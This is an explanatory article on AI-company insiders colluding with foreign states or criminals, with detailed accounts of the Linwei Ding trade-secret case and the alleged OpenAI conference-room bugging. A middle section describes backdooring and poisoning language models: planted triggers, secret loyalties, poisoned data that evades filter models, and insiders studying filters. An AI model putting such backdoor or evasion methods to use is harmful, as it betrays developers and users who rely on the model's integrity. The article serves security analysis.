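# Collusion between AI company insiders and foreign governments or criminal groups

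## Insiders, outsiders and what there is to take

Collusion between AI company insiders and external actors is knowing cooperation between a person with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or secrets and an outside party that wants to exploit that access. The outside party may be a foreign government, a criminal group or an intermediary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two main sources of danger from the models that AI companies run in-house: insiders, who may be working with such parties, and models that misbehave of their own accord.

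Insiders include more than a company's employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. CISA calls it a collusive threat when one or more insiders work with an external party to compromise the organisation. It says these incidents frequently involve cybercriminals who recruit the insider for fraud, espionage or intellectual property theft. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion more broadly, as secret cooperation between multiple actors, which may include AI agents. Insider collusion is the narrower case in which a person inside the organisation and an external actor knowingly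 work together.

### Model weights and the people who can reach them

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can operate the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, singles the weights out for protection because they embody expensive computing power, processed training data and refinements to the algorithms. It adds that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

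Copies of the weights exist in several places. During training they sit in the memory of a cluster of specialised chips, and developers routinely save snapshots called checkpoints (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). Once a model is in service, the inference servers that answer requests also need the weights. Old models stay in storage, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to keep track of who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Another firm may also hold copies. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute its unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A partner's engineer with access to such a copy is as useful to a thief as an employee of the developer with the same access.

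Delaney and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: inference access, which lets a person send the model prompts and read its answers; fine-tuning access, which allows further training; and access to the weight files themselves. Many staff can do their jobs with inference access alone. Banerjee and Aarne point to two groups with much more access. Junior researchers and engineers who work directly on training can reach the training pipelines, the data and the weights, and they attract less attention than executives. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. Administrators of storage and inference systems and technicians who service the machines also belong on this list.

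Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the company's control. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Two kinds of control directly restrict anyone who might attempt exfiltration. Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, so an external actor has to recruit a second insider or deceive one. An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected network in a given time. At ten gigabytes a day, copying two terabytes over the network would take 200 days, but the limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

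### What an external actor may want

An outsider may want a copy of a model's weights, access to a restricted model, the knowledge used to build one, or a change to the model itself, and each of these requires a different kind of insider.

A copy of the weights gives the most lasting control. Bengio and colleagues compare the danger of stolen closed weights to that of published weights, except that stolen weights may lack all of the precautions a publisher would take. The new holder can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall or update the copy. Delaney and colleagues add that a holder could use the model to automate its own AI research. To do any of this, the holder needs the chips and engineers to run the model, which a state is more likely to have than a small criminal group.

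An insider can give outsiders the use of a restricted model without stealing any files. One kind of restricted model is an internal model, which a company's staff use but the company has not released. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had an early version of its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before its launch. Staff may also have access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make the released version refuse dangerous requests. Companies make these versions for legitimate reasons. For example, Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. An insider with access to such a version could type in an outsider's questions and pass back the answers, and the traffic would consist of ordinary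 text. The outsider gains only what the restricted model can do beyond models that anyone can already use, and this advantage shrinks when a comparable model comes out.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as harder to protect than weights, though not impossible, mainly because they have no single location. They are in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and an insider can convey some of them in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. A limit on outbound data that would delay a two-terabyte transfer for months would not stop a paragraph of explanation. Weights give a buyer one model, which becomes outdated, while insights help a buyer that trains its own models build better ones. A government with a domestic AI industry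 therefore has good reason to want insights, while an extortion gang has little use for them except to sell them on.

The remaining aim is to damage or alter the model without taking it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The common form of subversion is a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on government software. The model then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more ambitious form, a secret loyalty, in which the model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger, but they judge that current models lack the abilities this would require.

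Planting a backdoor does not always require an insider. Much of the data for a model's initial training comes from the public internet, where anyone can plant text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In their real-world example, a security researcher weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories, without an insider's help. But an outsider cannot control whether planted text gets through the company's filters. The later stages of training use mostly private data, so attacking them generally requires an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass them.

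Some poisoned training examples are very hard to catch. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to remove them even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Cruder tampering is easier to find. Setting some weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump above the values developers log with each checkpoint. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now warns in its revised guide for organisations that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

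Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt sabotage or subversion. They do not count criminal groups among the main suspects, because those groups would make more money with less effort by stealing weights or running ordinary ransomware attacks. They base this judgment on incentives rather than a count of cases.

### How cooperation begins

Sometimes the insider makes the first approach. CISA lists personal gain and grievance as the usual motives of malicious insiders. The grievances include a missed promotion, too little recognition, or dismissal. Some insiders have stolen proprietary data in the false hope that it would advance their careers. An insider who has already decided to sell only has to find a buyer, so the company may have no outside approach to detect.

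In other cases the outsider makes the first approach and recruits with money or an appeal to belief. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology and foreign recruitment among the motives of insiders who might tamper with a model. Criminal groups can recruit quite openly. *Insider Threats*, an unsigned online guide, describes groups that buy credentials and access from employees through Telegram and dark-web forums. RAND includes bribery in its list of 38 ways to steal model weights. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups bribery with extortion and insider threats under human intelligence.

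External actors can also use extortion to make an insider cooperate. They may threaten to expose something the insider wants hidden, or a government may put pressure on relatives who live within its reach. The coerced insider may have no grievance and no wish for money, so a company that looks only for resentment or debt will miss them. A safe way to report the threat could help. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask whether companies train staff to recognise coercion and whether employees who believe they are targets have a confidential channel for reporting it. Bribery can also turn into coercion, because an insider who has accepted one payment has given the payer something to expose.

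Finally, the external actor may get its own person hired. *Insider Threats* gives the example of North Korean IT workers who use fake identities to get jobs as remote contractors. A planted hire has the same authorised access as any colleague but is loyal to the external actor from the start. Monitoring for changes in conduct therefore has no earlier period of loyal conduct to compare against, and the background check is the best chance to stop such a person. Delaney and colleagues do not expect vetting to be enough, and warn that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security.

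Employees who help outsiders unwittingly belong in none of these groups. CISA counts it as an unintentional threat when an employee lets a stranger follow them through a secure door, mislays a storage device or opens an infected attachment. Outsiders can cause such mistakes deliberately, and Security Today reports that the agency's 2026 guide includes AI-generated phishing messages and deepfakes among the methods. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an imagined attack of this sort, in which Chinese operatives steal several engineers' credentials through targeted phishing, learn how the company filters its data, and poison a coding model without any employee's agreement. The deceived employees are victims, even though the logs may show that all the damage was done through their accounts. They will usually stop and report the matter when they discover the deception, whereas a colluding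 employee can answer questions, choose when to act and try another method if the first fails.

### What each side contributes

Banerjee and Aarne profile states and insiders separately, and each is strong where the other is weak. An insider has legitimate access and knows the internal systems and the gaps in their monitoring, but is limited to one person's permissions and expertise. A state has ample money, skilled teams and zero-day exploits (attacks on software flaws that the maker does not yet know about), but it still has to gain access. It may also hesitate to use a zero-day exploit on a lesser target, because its supply is limited and an exploit loses its value once discovered.

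When the two cooperate, an engineer who can read the weights but does not know how to move terabytes unnoticed can get tools and instructions from professionals. The external actor learns from the engineer which logs the security team reviews and which requests look routine. Stolen weights are worth little to a person with no hardware and no customer, but the external actor can buy them or find a buyer.

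A government can also offer refuge. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and consider the threat of prosecution a partial deterrent. A promise of safety in another country weakens that deterrent, which depends on the insider being within reach of arrest. Criminal groups can pay, but few can offer comparable refuge.

Cooperation therefore changes the kind of attacker a company faces. Nevo and colleagues grade attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the most capable states. They match these grades to five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* also outlines. An insider with modest skills and a state's support may be closer to the top of the attacker scale than to the bottom. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend security tests in which the simulated insider is backed by a nation-state intelligence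 service. But working together also puts both parties at risk, because messages, payments and meetings leave evidence that a lone thief would not create.

### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

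Brief news searches in October 2026 found no confirmed theft since then, though they are weaker evidence than a systematic review. The most recent insider case is the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom US authorities accuse of hiding a recording device in the company's offices. It has not so far added a confirmed theft to the record. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own account, given while the FBI was still investigating.

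The record is only limited evidence of how safe the weights are. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and one that does may prefer not to disclose it. A government that obtained a rival's model would also have strong reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also report that some developers have made no public commitments on security, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Thefts of other AI secrets are better documented. For example, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China in a case that involved trade secrets but no model weights.

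## The Google engineer convicted of economic espionage for China

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stand. Accounts from before August, such as the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, are therefore out of date on the espionage counts.

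Most of the detail about what Ding did comes from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which is the prosecution's account. The surviving verdict confirms its central allegation that he stole Google's trade secrets, but the jury could convict him without accepting every detail.

### From the first upload to the arrest

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He helped improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips many companies use to train their models. The job gave him authorised access to information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models it supports.

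On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, and he continued on and off until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them.

Published figures for how much the engineer took vary. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. By the post-trial hearings, they counted 1,255 documents totaling roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The figure of more than 2,000 pages, reported in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* and many other reports, seems to cover only part of that total.

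About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company, sent Ding several emails indicating that he had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu wanted to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. Ding went to China at the end of October 2022, stayed for almost five months and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu without telling Google.

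By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. On 20 November Ding signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Four days later he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) calls this the most important presentation of his life. That month he also sent colleagues a Zhisuan document that referred to their experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

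On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and Google noticed. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information, and he did not mention the earlier uploads or either company. Prosecutors said at trial that he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would put the download after the affidavit.

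On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access, searched his network history and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

Agents arrested him in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Eleven months later, a grand jury returned a superseding indictment charging him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, one of each for every category of secret. After an 11-day trial, the jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

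### What he took

The seven categories cover the hardware and software for training and running large models. Three cover Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip it designs for AI: the specifications of the chip's main components, the design and performance of the machines built around it, and the software that lets thousands of these chips work together. Two cover the equivalent GPU machines and their software. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed chip that moves large amounts of data quickly between machines.

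None of the categories includes model weights, so Ding could not have run Gemini, Google's own model, from these files, and prosecutors did not claim he could. The documents are closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, although they describe the infrastructure rather than the training methods.

It is uncertain how much a rival could have gained from the files. A TPU blueprint is of little use without a manufacturer that can make the chip, but the cluster software needs no factory, and it was the part Zhisuan proposed to sell. The indictment describes no occasion on which Ding gave a Google file to Rongshu, an investor or an official, and the FBI found the files in his own accounts.

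### What economic espionage requires

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove theft of trade secrets under section 1832, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a secret, intended it to economically benefit anyone other than its owner (including the defendant), and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count.

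Section 1831, on economic espionage, requires instead that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality (roughly, a body that a foreign government controls) or a foreign agent. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage counts dismissed before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused in 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that the word "espionage" in the statutory section's title did not add a requirement missing from its text. A person can therefore commit economic espionage without speaking to an official, if he takes the secrets intending to benefit a foreign government.

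The evidence on that point was mostly from late 2023. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies promoting domestic AI. In December he applied to a government talent programme, and an internal Zhisuan memo listed government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to serve. But the thefts that prosecutors presented to the jury took place between May 2022 and April 2023. At a hearing in June 2026 Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never connected the later plans with the earlier copying.

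Prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned from May 2022 to build a company and make it succeed through partnerships with Chinese state bodies. They also argued that the December 2023 download, by which time he was openly seeking state support, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that the government had not told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

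The acquittal depends heavily on how prosecutors framed the case. In the order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, Chhabria limited his finding to Ding's knowledge and intent during "the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe". He did not rule out that Ding meant to help the Chinese state at other times. If prosecutors had charged the December download separately, they would have had much better evidence of intent for that date. But they would still have had to persuade the court that downloading files Ding had already stolen was a new theft.

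Chhabria also called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Christine Adams and Tony Brown, two practising lawyers, likewise comment in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. This is a problem for prosecutors, because an engineer with no settled plan for his stolen files can do just as much damage to his employer.

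Earlier convictions had a clearer link to a state. Xu Jiaqiang, a Chinese software engineer who stole his employer's source code, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret* identifies China's National Health and Family Planning Commission as the body he meant to benefit. In Ding's case, prosecutors could point to policies and to customers he hoped to win, but not to any agency that had dealt with him while he was copying files.

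### The defence's account

Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors had failed to show that he meant to use them for his company or for China (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026)). The definition mainly requires that the information have value because others do not know it, and that its owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

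The jury rejected this defence, and on 29 June 2026 Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or grant a new trial on the theft counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He had also rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. He had let the charges go to trial, but had shown some sympathy for the larger complaint that the government was treating a commercial dispute as a matter of state because China was involved. In April 2025 he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would have left the case alone if it had concerned another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

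### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that Chhabria went above the usual range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Chhabria had called Ding's conduct feeble in August, but at sentencing he described it as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions may be right if Ding copied the material systematically without a systematic plan for using it.

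Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of his fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal this kind of acquittal because a successful appeal would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. As of 20 October 2026, there was no report of a decision on either appeal.

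### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. The law, enacted in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The department had first used the law against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*.

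The sanctions are fairly narrow. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury put them on its "menu-based" list, for parties that face selected restrictions rather than a full asset freeze. The Straits Times wrote that asset freezes and banking restrictions were also possible. Certain transactions needed to wind down existing dealings remain lawful until 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026)).

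MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and is trying to have the sanctions lifted. Prosecutors allege a signed agreement, and the State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed money, so the dispute may be about whether the investment was completed. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI owed nothing to stolen secrets.

Sanctions are an executive decision, so the department did not have to prove its case to a jury. The sanctions do not fill the gap that Chhabria found, because a company can benefit from a theft without any government benefiting.

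### Talent plans as an incentive

Prosecutors describe a talent plan as a state programme that offers researchers abroad a salary, research funds, laboratory space or other rewards for bringing their knowledge to China. In December 2023, Ding applied to one sponsored by Shanghai's municipal government. He wrote that his product would give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". Prosecutors do not allege that Shanghai accepted him or paid him.

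Such a talent plan spares a government much of the work of recruitment. It advertises its rewards openly and engineers apply with an account of what they can offer, so an intelligence officer doesn't have to find an engineer with access, approach him and risk exposure. Officials don't need to ask for a stolen document or know that an applicant has one. But the rewards favour people whose knowledge is valuable and hard to obtain, and some of that knowledge belongs to their employers.

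Chenguang Gong, an engineer who received a 46-month sentence for stealing missile-detection secrets, also had alleged ties to talent-programme recruitment, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*. Two cases are too few to show how often applicants steal, and an application is not itself evidence of theft. Ding applied about eight months after the last upload for which the jury convicted him. His application can show what he hoped to do with the knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a talent plan prompted him to take it.

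### Whether the case is collusion

Ding was certainly an insider. The difficulty is to find an outside party with whom he knowingly cooperated.

Rongshu is the best candidate for an outside collaborator. Its chief executive was offering Ding money and a title while Ding was copying files relevant to its business. But Ding began copying them before the emails that prosecutors cite, and a company may recruit a Google engineer for his skill without wanting his employer's documents. The grand jury charged only Ding, and it did not allege that Rongshu asked for files or knew that he had them.

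Zhisuan was Ding's own company, so in taking files for it he was stealing for himself, unless others there knew about the files. Colleagues and investors at Zhisuan heard that he could replicate Google's platform, which might have made a careful listener suspicious but isn't enough to prove that they knew about the theft.

The public evidence concerning the Chinese state consists of an application and some sales plans. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. In this case, they produced no evidence of any of these with an official from the period of the copying.

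On the present evidence, Ding was an insider who stole secrets and was looking for backers, and collusion remains unproven. The case is still relevant to the risk of collusion because he had collected the secrets before he had a government partner, so a state that wanted them would only have needed to accept his application.

### Why nobody noticed for so long

Google took nineteen months to discover the first upload. Prosecutors say its defences included guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, restricted access to sensitive files and a system that logged certain transfers of data out of the network. Their list is not an independent audit, and they had a reason to make it impressive, since the law protects only secrets that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep.

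Access restrictions did not stop Ding, because his job gave him access to the confidential files. Copying the text through Apple Notes helped him evade immediate detection, according to prosecutors. They do not explain how, but a monitoring system that tracks known confidential files could easily miss a new PDF containing the same text. The uploads may also have attracted less attention because they went to an account on Google's own cloud service.

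The volume was also small. He copied 1,255 documents over the year, an average of fewer than four a day. If each of the 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they would total 1.4 gigabytes, so a limit of ten gigabytes a day on outgoing data would not have slowed him.

On 29 December 2023, Google's investigators reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee scan Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee told them that Ding had asked to have his badge scanned periodically while he travelled so that he would appear to be at the office. Mint, drawing on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, identifies the employee as an intern. No one has publicly alleged that the intern knew about the files, so any help with the theft appears to have been unwitting.

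The badge trick cannot explain why a year of copying went unnoticed, because the three scans that prosecutors date took place seven months after those uploads ended. The scans hid his absence and perhaps his other career. They also risked exposing him, because Google had an automatic alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", for accounts in use at one place while the owner's badge opened a door at another. Prosecutors do not say whether it went off. They also do not explain how Ding accounted for his five months in China the previous winter, although Google told staff to report remote work abroad and automatically limited network access from there.

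Google's records revealed the uploads once somebody searched them. The company had reason to search on 8 December, when it knew that Ding had sent confidential files to a personal account. Instead, according to prosecutors, it accepted his signed assurance and left his network access in place for three more weeks. Google ended that access after learning, from outside its monitoring systems, that Ding had appeared on stage in Beijing as the chief executive of another company.

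## The recording device at OpenAI

*United States v. Alfozan* is a pending criminal case in San Francisco against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, according to EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, although officials have treated the case as a national security matter since announcing it.

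OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. Its staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. On 19 October Alex Tse, a magistrate judge, ordered him held without bail because he might flee. He was indicted on 27 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*.

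On 23 November prosecutors told the court about hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer and asked Judge Tse to keep him in jail. Tse ordered his release the next day on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew, stay in northern California and avoid contact with OpenAI's employees.

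Prosecutors asked a federal judge on 25 November to revoke the release. The hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, and no ruling had been reported as of that date. The trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

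### What OpenAI found

The recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, was in a USB port on the back of the conference room's television. A USB port supplies power, so nobody would have needed to come back to change a battery. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

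Tom's Hardware identifies the hardware as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a cheap, thumb-sized circuit board with built-in Wi-Fi, popular with hobbyists. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and was designed to evade detection. Both descriptions can be true, because a skilled engineer can add encryption and audio software to an ordinary board.

After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it recorded Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. That day he left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff found a second, similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card. Older footage showed him near the conference room eight times in September. He was not authorized to enter the room or attend meetings there.

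According to a photo caption on KQED's site, the footage of 5 October shows him planting a recorder, but other accounts describe him checking the spot where staff had already found one. Looking behind the television would not prove that he had put anything there, although the recorder in his bag makes an innocent explanation harder.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to analyse the device and identify who planted it, and that it had evidence he intended to plant more. Business Today's *Spy device in OpenAI office* also quotes the company's assurance about weights, source code and customer data. That assurance did not cover conversations, which a hidden recorder collects.

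### What prosecutors allege

Prosecutors say Alfozan began his research weeks before the device appeared. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly asked an internal AI tool at OpenAI where outside partners usually met the company's staff and which meetings were taking place that day in a particular room. He also looked for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, says he also made queries about HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, and accessed a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

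He allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, listen live through a browser and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Investigators who searched his home and phone reported finding similar electronic parts, and photographs of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere in OpenAI's offices.

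The filing of 23 November contains the most serious new evidence. Prosecutors said that investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. In many of these, they said, people discussed "what may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, made AI transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. His phone also held a photograph of what looks like a confidential term sheet (a summary of a proposed deal) for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

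At the hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings. Only dozens of them were of meetings at OpenAI, so the total is a poor measure of how much he may have taken from the company.

Public reports do not explain how the recordings could span the month if someone installed the recorder on 28 September and staff found it on 30 September. Whoever made them may have placed a device there earlier, used a different one or recorded on a phone. Some of the recordings might also be of conversations that person took part in, which would be a different matter from bugging other people's meetings.

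Prosecutors say that while he was making the recordings he was in frequent contact with "various people affiliated with the Saudi government". The best-documented contact is an unnamed member of the royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that this person told him on WhatsApp that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", a common way to agree. He had said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested and the shares were his to keep. Many employees wait for that reason, but the wait would also have kept him inside the company.

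Much of the remaining evidence concerns the risk that Alfozan would flee. He had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby son. His wife and son instead left on 10 October, the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover whatever bail the court set, which Tse said looked like "a blank check". The consulate also promised not to give him travel documents, but this did not reassure prosecutors, because the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

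### What the defence says

Alfozan's lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. One of them, David Rizk, argued in a filing on 20 November that Alfozan had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had been open with investigators, even giving them access to his phone.

The defence says the one-way tickets were for a family visit. Alfozan planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation of the devices, according to AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*. Another of his lawyers, William Pernik, said Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November. These are good reasons to doubt that he planned to disappear. The timing of the tickets helps him less than it seems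 to, because the alleged queries about meeting rooms began on 17 August, six weeks before the alleged installation.

Rizk's motion for release also said prosecutors had acknowledged finding "no new evidence" to support the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, or the speculation that he was an unregistered foreign agent for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reproduces the passage from a CNBC report. The Times of Israel, citing The New York Times, reported that prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent.

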